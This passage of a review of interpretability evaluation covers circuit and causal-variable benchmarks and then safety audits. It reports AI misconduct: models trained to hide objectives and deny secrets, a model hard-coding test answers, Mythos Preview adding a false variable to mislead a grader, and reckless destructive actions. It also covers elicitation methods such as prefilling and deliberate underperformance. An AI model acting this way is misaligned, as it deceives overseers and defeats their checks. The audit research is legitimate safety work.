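| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
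| Random | 0.72 | – | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients improve on plain EAP. By these averages, the improvement is large on CPR and very small on CMD. They also found that counterfactual activations work better than other replacements, such as averages, and that a method that learns a mask over the connections does well. Scoring connections usually worked better than scoring whole components, though for Llama on MCQA the component version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the connection version.

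The best methods score nearly perfectly on the familiar tasks. With Llama, EAP-IG on inputs has a CMD of 0.01 on IOI and 0.00 on arithmetic, but 0.22 on the harder ARC questions.

The last column is a reason for caution because it is the only one with a known right answer, and it ranks the methods differently from the others. EAP-IG on inputs, the best method overall by faithfulness, is the worst of the four at finding the connections that are actually there. EAP with average activations comes second, despite being by far the worst on faithfulness. However, this column covers a single small network, and InterpBench models have unusually small gradients, which may handicap some of these methods more than others.

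### Swapping the inner sum

Claims about causal variables are more specific than claims about circuits, so they need a different test. This test also uses activation patching, but it patches only part of an activation. For example, if some part holds the inner sum in the problems 2 × (3 + 5) and 3 × (2 + 1), copying that part from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 16 to 2 × 3 = 6.

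The test can fail in two ways. If the model still answers 16, the copied part had no effect on the answer. If it gives 9, the answer to the second problem, the researcher has copied the multiplier along with the sum.

The difficulty is finding the right part, since a variable seldom occupies a few neurons of its own. DAS assumes that it occupies a subspace, and learns which one. With $b$ for the activation in the first problem and $s$ for the one in the second, the swap is

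$$b' = b + R^\top (R s - R b)$$

The rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. $Rb$ and $Rs$ are the coordinates of $b$ and $s$ along these directions, and the formula replaces $Rb$ with $Rs$.

Suppose activations have two entries and the inner sum lies along the direction $R = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The activation $b = (8,\ 4)$ gives a reading of 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, and $s = (1,\ 3)$ gives 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The swap replaces $b$'s reading with that of $s$ by moving $b$ by 3 − 8 = −5 along $R$, to (8 − 3, 4 − 4) = (5, 0), which gives a reading of 3. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), which might hold the multiplier, the reading is −4 both before and after.

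To learn $R$, researchers write the hypothesised algorithm as a short program and use it to work out the correct answer $y$ after each swap. They then adjust $R$, leaving the model's own weights alone, to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P(y \mid \text{model with } b' \text{ in place of } b)$$

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the model gives the answer the program predicts.

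*MIB* accepts any "featurizer", an invertible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers, together with a choice of which numbers hold the variable. For DAS, the function is a rotation. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with three other ways of dividing up an activation: its ordinary entries (which they call neurons), its principal components and the latents of an SAE. For each of these three, a mask trained on labelled pairs picks the entries to swap. The SAE method therefore also uses supervision here, and the comparison tests whether SAE latents are better units than neurons.

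These are average accuracies over all layers for 12 combinations of a variable with Gemma or Llama:

| Units | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAS | 68% |
| Neurons | 61% |
| SAE latents | 56% |
| Principal components | 52% |
| Whole activation | 48% |

SAE latents scored below neurons in all 12 cases. When only the best layer for each method is counted, they scored higher than neurons in three cases, by one percentage point each time. Mueller and colleagues add that the SAEs' results vary widely, sometimes approaching the best methods and sometimes the worst. For this purpose, SAEs are no improvement on the model's own neurons, even though they took a lot of computation to train.

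DAS clearly failed on one variable, the carried digit in Gemma's additions, where it scored 31%, compared with 33% for neurons and 29% for swapping the whole activation. A low score can mean either that the method is bad or that the hypothesis about the model is wrong. Here, the methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma may add numbers without computing a carry the way the program does.

High scores also need careful interpretation. For the final answer in MCQA, swapping the whole activation scores 100% at the best layer in both Gemma and Llama. The activation at that layer evidently already contains the model's answer, so a method can pass the test without separating the variable from anything else. Averages over layers are therefore more useful, although they include layers where the variable may not exist.

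### An open competition

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held an open competition on *MIB*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome. The workshop received 99 submissions, but the competition drew only four entries, with ten methods in total. Three entries were for circuits and one was for causal variables. Two entries came from overlapping groups at LMU Munich. Another came from a team at the Technion in Israel that included two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov.

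Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, on the theory that different methods err in different places. Their simplest entry averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Another refines EAP-IG's scores by edge pruning, which trains a mask over the connections and is slower but more precise. The hybrid entry averages all four sets of scores.

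In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) at the Technion still scored connections with EAP-IG but changed how they built a circuit from the scores. They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose scores were too uncertain. For GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of the connections had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others. The team also reserved a share of each circuit for connections with positive scores. They replaced the usual step-by-step selection with integer programming, which searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

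All circuit teams had to submit entries for GPT-2 on IOI, Qwen on IOI, and Qwen on MCQA. The table gives average scores on the private test.

| Entry | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Average of three EAP methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| EAP-IG refined by edge pruning | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 1.83 |
| Technion entry | 0.04 | 1.55 |

The hybrid scored 15% higher than the baseline on CPR, which means its circuits do the task better. Most of the improvement seems to come from edge pruning, since simple averaging brought no gain by itself. The hybrid only tied with the baseline on CMD, so its circuits are no closer to what the model does.

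Arad and colleagues describe the Technion entry's CMD scores as especially strong, but on these three combinations the entry did no better than the baseline on either measure. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test set. The organisers' tables are labelled as covering the private test, but their baseline scores for these combinations match those Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test. The baseline did slightly worse on the public test, so comparing the entries with those scores makes them look better than they should.

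Nikankin and colleagues compared their method with a baseline on the public test and beat it on four of six combinations for each measure. Most of the gains were tiny. For GPT-2 on IOI, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294 and CPR rose from 2.49 to 2.51. But the published CPR of EAP-IG, which should be the same baseline, is 1.85 on that test. The gap between the two baseline scores is far larger than the gap between the baseline and the new method. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the published baselines exactly. Until teams agree on a baseline's score, differences this small aren't evidence of progress.

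The team's detailed results are more interesting than its ranking. Dropping unstable connections, whose effect varies from sample to sample, raised CPR on all six validation sets but worsened CMD on four of them. For Qwen on IOI, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Some of the dropped connections evidently matter to what the model does. Integer programming also found circuits with much higher total scores than the step-by-step method did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this to mean that the scores don't closely reflect the connections' true importance. If they are right, better ways of selecting connections can't help much until the scores improve.

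The third circuit entry, by Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scores complete paths from input to output instead of single connections. It did well on IOI with GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. Its CMD on the same task with Qwen was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits.

The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop. By June 2026, the *circuit localization* page on Wizwand, a third-party tracker, listed a newer method, GIM, in first place for CPR on MCQA (2.52) and the easier ARC questions (2.36). These scores are hard to interpret without knowing which models were used, since EAP-IG's CPR on IOI alone ranges from 1.63 with Qwen to 3.20 with Gemma.

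Newer methods don't always score higher. EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG, was designed to better handle gradients that level off. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the two on IOI in an ordinarily trained model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The area under the faithfulness curve in the ordinary model was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP. In the other model, it was 0.60 and −0.70. A negative area means the circuits were worse overall than no circuit. EAP-IG also scored higher on a second task, and it still did when the researchers changed how they built circuits from the scores.

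### The non-linear entries

The only entry for causal variables, from a team led by Lea Hirlimann, had the largest gains of the competition. The team extended DAS in two ways. One version adds a small network with non-linear operations during training. The simpler one, which the organisers call "orthogonal", passes the features only through tanh, a function that maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

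| Llama-3.1 8B | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| City's country | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| City's language | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Carried digit | 54% | 53% | – |
| MCQA, position of the answer | 77% | – | 81% |
| MCQA, answer | 94% | – | 95% |

The gains are 8 to 12 percentage points on facts about cities and much smaller elsewhere. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, warn that flexible featurizers may be able to find almost any variable, including ones that the model doesn't have. They want further checks before anyone concludes that the learned features are the model's own.

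### Can every algorithm fit every network?

The warning refers to a proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS rotates an activation before swapping part of it, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, allows any invertible function in place of the rotation. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when any such function can be used.

Sutter and colleagues proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must form a countable set, as they do for text. Different inputs must lead to different activations at every layer. For each output, every layer must have some activation that can produce it. And the network must be large enough, with its layers in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. They argue that ordinary language models come close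 to meeting all four.

The arithmetic example illustrates why. Suppose a network has memorised its answers and never computes an inner sum. Its activation still identifies the problem, so a sufficiently complicated function can look up "2 × (3 + 5)" and write 2 and 8 into two new slots. A researcher then replaces the 8 with a 3. The function's inverse receives 2 and 3, and only needs to return an activation that makes the network output 6. The swap test succeeds perfectly even though the function, rather than the network, did the arithmetic.

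Because the proof shows only that such functions exist, Sutter and colleagues tested whether they can be learned in practice by training invertible networks of increasing size as alignment maps. On IOI, the hypothesised variable was which of the two names comes first in the second half of the sentence. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task.

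A small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects share the same relation ("same" or "different") gave a similar result. Linear maps found the intermediate judgements in the early layers but not in the third. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, so where the network seemed to do its work depended on the kind of map used. Even the non-linear maps never found a variable that simply copied the first object, although the proof guarantees that a suitable map exists.

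Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a model stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, success is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. Probing researchers had already argued over the same trade-off without settling it.

### The reply: solutions must generalise

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop both DAS and *MIB*, gives the fullest answer with Harding and Icard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept the theorem and see it as a stronger version of an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, almost any object implements almost any program.

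They reply that implementing an algorithm is different from being explained by it. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, because such a map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But people usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do next, as well as account for the cases they have already seen.

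Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Similarly, a map that picks out something the network itself uses should keep working with new names, numbers or wording, while a map that works as a lookup table would have no entries for them.

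Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Exposing the problem therefore took a test set with new names rather than an ordinary held-out set. Sutter and colleagues also conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part, so the two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

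The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't supply a rule. Someone still has to decide what counts as a new case, and a more powerful map might pass a later version of the test. Training a map on more cases also gives researchers better evidence that the variable is present across the whole task, but leaves fewer cases for testing whether the map has merely memorised its training cases.

Linear maps are safer, but Sutter and colleagues found that even these sometimes score higher than the model does on the task itself, which suggests that they can learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though there are examples in small networks. That is some reason to keep using linear maps, but researchers have mostly looked with linear tools, which may miss variables stored non-linearly.

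### Are the winning entries exposed?

The objection doesn't apply in the same form to the circuit entries, because they choose among connections the model already has and don't learn a function that could do the task in its place. The hybrid's win is weak because it came on CPR, which gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model.

Hirlimann's entries are more exposed to the theorem, but less than the word "non-linear" suggests. According to Arad and colleagues, the added network is active only during training. If the featurizer that the leaderboard scores is then no more flexible than a rotation, the theorem doesn't cover it, and the extra network is better seen as helping to find a good rotation. The scores support this reading. If the gains came from a map powerful enough to do the task itself, the more flexible version should have gained more, but on facts about cities the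 two versions are within a point of each other. The organisers also credit the entries' use of fewer dimensions, which would make overfitting harder.

The test proposed in the reply is still needed. *MIB* already contains a suitable one, because its private IOI set uses new names, and Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names. Hirlimann's team did not submit results for IOI. The largest gains came on RAVEL, the only dataset for which the organisers list a single test set and no private one. Training the same featurizers on a copy of Llama with random weights would be another useful check.

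## What do tests on safety tasks show?

Benchmarks for detection, steering and circuits specify in advance what a method has to find. The experiment with harmful-intent probes also specified this, although its task came from safety work. A safety team that examines a new model has a harder problem, because it doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong. Researchers imitate this situation by training a fault into a model and asking investigators to find it.

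Tests on safety tasks began with image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network. A trojan makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present. The triggers were small patches on the picture, artistic styles, or ordinary objects. For example, a fork in the picture could make the network answer "cicada". The researchers tested whether interpretability tools helped crowdworkers recognise the triggers.

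The network had four more trojans with secret triggers, including a spoon, a carrot and a chair. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) lists the guesses of five entrants, who could use any method to find them. Its organisers call trojans "a basic sanity check" for interpretability tools. The description is fair because a trojan is one simple rule and the investigators know it exists.

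### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published an auditing game. They trained a hidden objective into a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, and had four teams try to identify it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the two stages of training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to this paper, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, for instance, and dislike advice to see a doctor. Further training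 taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win the game, an investigator has to find the objective behind the odd habits, which is to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI agent that can play it many times. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. To counter this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Repetition alone could explain much of this gain, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would win at least once 43% of the time. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the results may be too favourable.

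Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both important to the agent's success. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The useful SAE may therefore have worked as an elaborate way to search for the incriminating text. In a real audit, such text might be very rare or absent.

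### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that works without the incriminating text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed form is a few short passages of English. One copy of the language model, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into text. Another copy, $R$, turns the text back into an activation. After some practice on summaries, the two train together to lower the loss

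$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \|h - R(V(h))\|_2^2\ \right]$$

As with SAEs, the loss rewards reconstruction. It doesn't require the text to be true, and NLAs do produce false statements. Given a passage about Korean history, one NLA produced text that named a source the passage never mentions. Such errors remained about equally common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

For the auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained an NLA and a new SAE on generic text only and gave them to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper reports that agents with the NLA found the objective 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

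In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then applied the NLA to activations from the answer. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the behaviour a known bias of reward models. The SAE gave agents evidence of individual biases, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not of the general idea connecting them.

The result depended on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier research on the same model had located the idea of reward-model bias there. In other experiments they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, but the output of an NLA for that layer mentioned only specific biases, not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

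The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on the invented documents. When the Oxford paper appears in the NLA's output, the knowledge may come from the NLA's own weights rather than from the activation. The researchers think that training the NLA brings out knowledge the model already has. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to find the objective, but it makes the NLA's success weaker evidence that it reads activations accurately.

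When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. When they could search all the training data, they mostly searched the later stages and did worse, and the NLA helped. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

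### Getting a model to reveal a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of tools on simpler secrets. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying having it.

| Model | Secret | Investigator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Gemma-2-9B) | A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about | Name the word in one guess |
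| Side constraint (Llama-3.3-70B) | An instruction in a simple code, such as to reply in Polish | Describe the instruction in five guesses |
| User gender (Gemma-2-9B) | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Choose one of the two |

The investigator is a small language model that is given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the output of one tool.

Some tools only require talking to the model. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model complete it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may have less effect. Other tools use activations. The logit lens passes an activation from a middle layer straight to the output layer, to see which tokens it favours. For SAEs, Cywiński and colleagues ranked each latent $f$ by

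$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average activity on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of all text on which it is active. A latent with an average of 2 that is active on a tenth of all tokens scores 4.6 with natural logarithms. One with an average of only 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2. The formula thus favours latents that are unusual in other text.

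When the prompt was an ordinary request, tools that use activations clearly improved the investigator's guesses in most settings. The same tools generally did not help on the model from before the secret training, so the signal came from that training. The exception was the side-constraint model, which could already partly decode the instructions before that training.

When the prompt asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and gender models. The logit lens and SAEs helped less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which would leave no trace of the secret in the activations. On Taboo, no tool did well with direct questions, though prefilling improved when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

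In an earlier draft of the paper, the activation-based tools looked far better on Taboo because the researchers had trained the Taboo models only on conversations about the secret word, which biased the activations towards it. The advantage disappeared when they retrained the Taboo and gender models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in.

### AuditBench

AuditBench reduces this dependence on one training recipe by using more than one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular context. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

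The team taught each behaviour either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour under questioning, either by having them imitate discreet answers or with KTO, a method that also uses revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the models to hide them, this gives 56 models.

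The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, can write 25,000 tokens while it questions a model, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if a language-model judge decides that any guess describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
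| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes varied prompts, and the agent receives all the answers at once. Petri is a separate auditing agent that holds many conversations with the model in advance.

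The five tools that use activations are steering towards honesty, steering towards disclosure, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations. The tools' average effect depended on how the team had trained the model under investigation.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Average effect of the five tools, in percentage points |
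|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 |

Across all 56 models, these effects roughly cancel out. Honesty steering pulls the average down because it lowered the success rate by 13 points. Without it, the other four tools together would have a gain of about 3 points, compared with 16 to 23 points for the scaffolded tools. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

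But the test favoured the scaffolded tools in several ways. Tool outputs don't count towards the 25,000-token limit, so one call to a scaffolded tool gives the agent many extra exchanges with the model while using little of that limit. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, and these activations may not show a behaviour that needs a special context.

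Scaffolded text completion also leads because it does well on models that learned from documents. Among these models, it found the behaviour in 87% of runs on those trained to imitate discreet answers and 83% on those trained with KTO. Its overall rate of 58% implies an average of only about 31% on models that learned from demonstrations. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will tend to write more of them when given raw text to continue. The tool may thus succeed by recovering the training data, much as the useful SAE seems to have done in the auditing game.

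On the models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and the best gained only 2.1 points. These results don't show that conversation is enough to find every kind of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

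### When correct evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce accurate clues without improving the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They had developed their tools on 12 of the models by checking whether the outputs contained information about the hidden behaviour. This check is much quicker than a full investigation, but it poorly predicted whether the agent would succeed.

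One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE correctly showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coded answers. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as flattery.

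In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to invent good prompts itself.

A tool can also distract agents from methods that would have worked. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Agents with the summaries found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat, but their successes on a behaviour about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating those faults.

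SAEs made a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the SAE, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling and text completion, so the SAE was useful but not necessary. No activation-based tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user persona sampling revealed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained to imitate discreet answers, because these models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

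The size of this gap depends on the model used as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku 4.5, which was small even in 2025, and they expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. Their results are therefore better evidence about the clues each tool provides than about how well a current agent could use those clues.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A behaviour that researchers plant with a short, narrow round of training may be easier to find than one that emerges over a model's full training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. The retrained Taboo models are direct evidence of the problem. Planting can also make a fault harder to find, because the builders train the model to resist the questions an investigator would ask. Nobody knows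 which training method produces faults most like natural ones, so a tool's success on only one of them is weak evidence that it is useful in practice.

The investigators also know that there is a hidden behaviour to find, since every AuditBench model has one, and an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The score therefore can't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a harmless model, which matters a great deal when most models under examination may be harmless. False alarms are a real risk, as the false admissions under honesty steering show.

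Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two benign ones. But an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had also not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this test was easier than the auditing game.

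Both the auditing game and AuditBench score each investigation as a success or a failure. In the game, an agent that discovers dozens of the model's odd habits still loses if it misses the objective behind them. In AuditBench, an SAE that points to competitive programming earns no more credit than one that shows nothing relevant. A win rate measures what one investigator achieved with a tool, and a separate score for the evidence would help show whether a failure came from the tool or the investigator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did count the individual habits that agents found, and NLAs did not significantly increase that count.

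The evidence is also less independent than the number of studies suggests, because Marks is an author of the auditing game, the paper on the agents that replayed it, the secret-knowledge study, AuditBench, the NLA paper and the study of overt saboteurs.

### Interpretability before release

Testing tools on faults that nobody planted is more realistic, but there are no known answers to check the results against. Laboratories report such work publicly mainly in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included evaluations with tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs (which estimate how features influence an output) and SAEs as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The card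 for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has a section on the model's internals that covers large-scale monitoring of activations from reinforcement learning and an analysis of overly aggressive actions.

The clearest case of interpretability changing a finding comes from the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, and in the Russian example, even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They could check this explanation against the training data, much as they would against an answer key, and they found such examples there.

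In another case, interpretability tools mainly helped to explain behavior that researchers had already seen. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a simple sum and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. This reading is plausible, but it relies on the kind of statement about a model's reasoning that nobody can check directly.

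The evidence about bad intentions is harder to judge. During its training, Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a variable declaring that it had used none. The NLA text described this as a way to mislead a grader. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these were transgressive. The actions are visible without interpretability, but interpretability adds a claim about what the model represented when it took them.

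Laboratories also use these tools to estimate how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. If this happens often, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each answer by Opus 4.6 and counted the answer as test-aware if the NLA text for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the rate was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test.

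The researchers had no known answer to compare these rates against, so they checked whether the rates moved in the expected direction. The rates rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the researchers tried it. These results support comparisons between conditions but not the absolute figures. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer answers than checking the model's own words did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of an answer several thousand tokens long.

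In November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, while a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have shaped something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Estimating that effect requires an intervention rather than a count of more transcripts. Anthropic had tried one such intervention on Opus 4.6, steering it away from test awareness on nine alignment evaluations.

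## How did benchmark results change what researchers worked on?

Sparse autoencoders became the best-known tool of interpretability research after a public demonstration in May 2024. They began to lose that position in March 2025, two months after AxBench's first results, but benchmarks were only partly responsible. Comparisons with simple baselines mattered a great deal at Google DeepMind, though most were one-off experiments rather than benchmarks. Anthropic had started on its new direction before AxBench existed.

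### Why researchers adopted SAEs

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two measurements from 2023. In one, a team at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The Anthropic team also trained an SAE on its model and found the latents much easier to understand. A group led by Hoagy Cunningham had published similar results a month earlier.

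What made SAEs famous was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic opened to the public on 23 May 2024. Anthropic had found a latent that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and fixed it at a high value while the model ran. Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same procedure, describe the steps. The researcher replaces the chosen latent's value $z$ with a constant $\alpha$, runs the decoder, and adds back whatever part of the activation $x$ the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the change to the one latent cancels out, which leaves

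$$x' = x + (\alpha - z)\,d$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction. With $\alpha = 10$, a question about cookery, where the latent is at 0, gets 10 times $d$. A question about San Francisco that already has the latent at 4 gets 6 times $d$. The model brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question was.

Anthropic did not test whether simply telling the model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge would have worked as well. AxBench made this comparison for other concepts eight months later, and Wu and colleagues used the bridge as the example in the diagram of their method.

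### The rush and the early doubts

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote AxBench, recalled in a 2026 account that junior researchers in this period thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. He dates the period from Golden Gate Claude to 26 March 2025. Laboratories had also invested heavily in SAEs. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team released GemmaScope in August 2024, the same month Potts complained publicly that the field had converged on SAEs without a record of empirical success.

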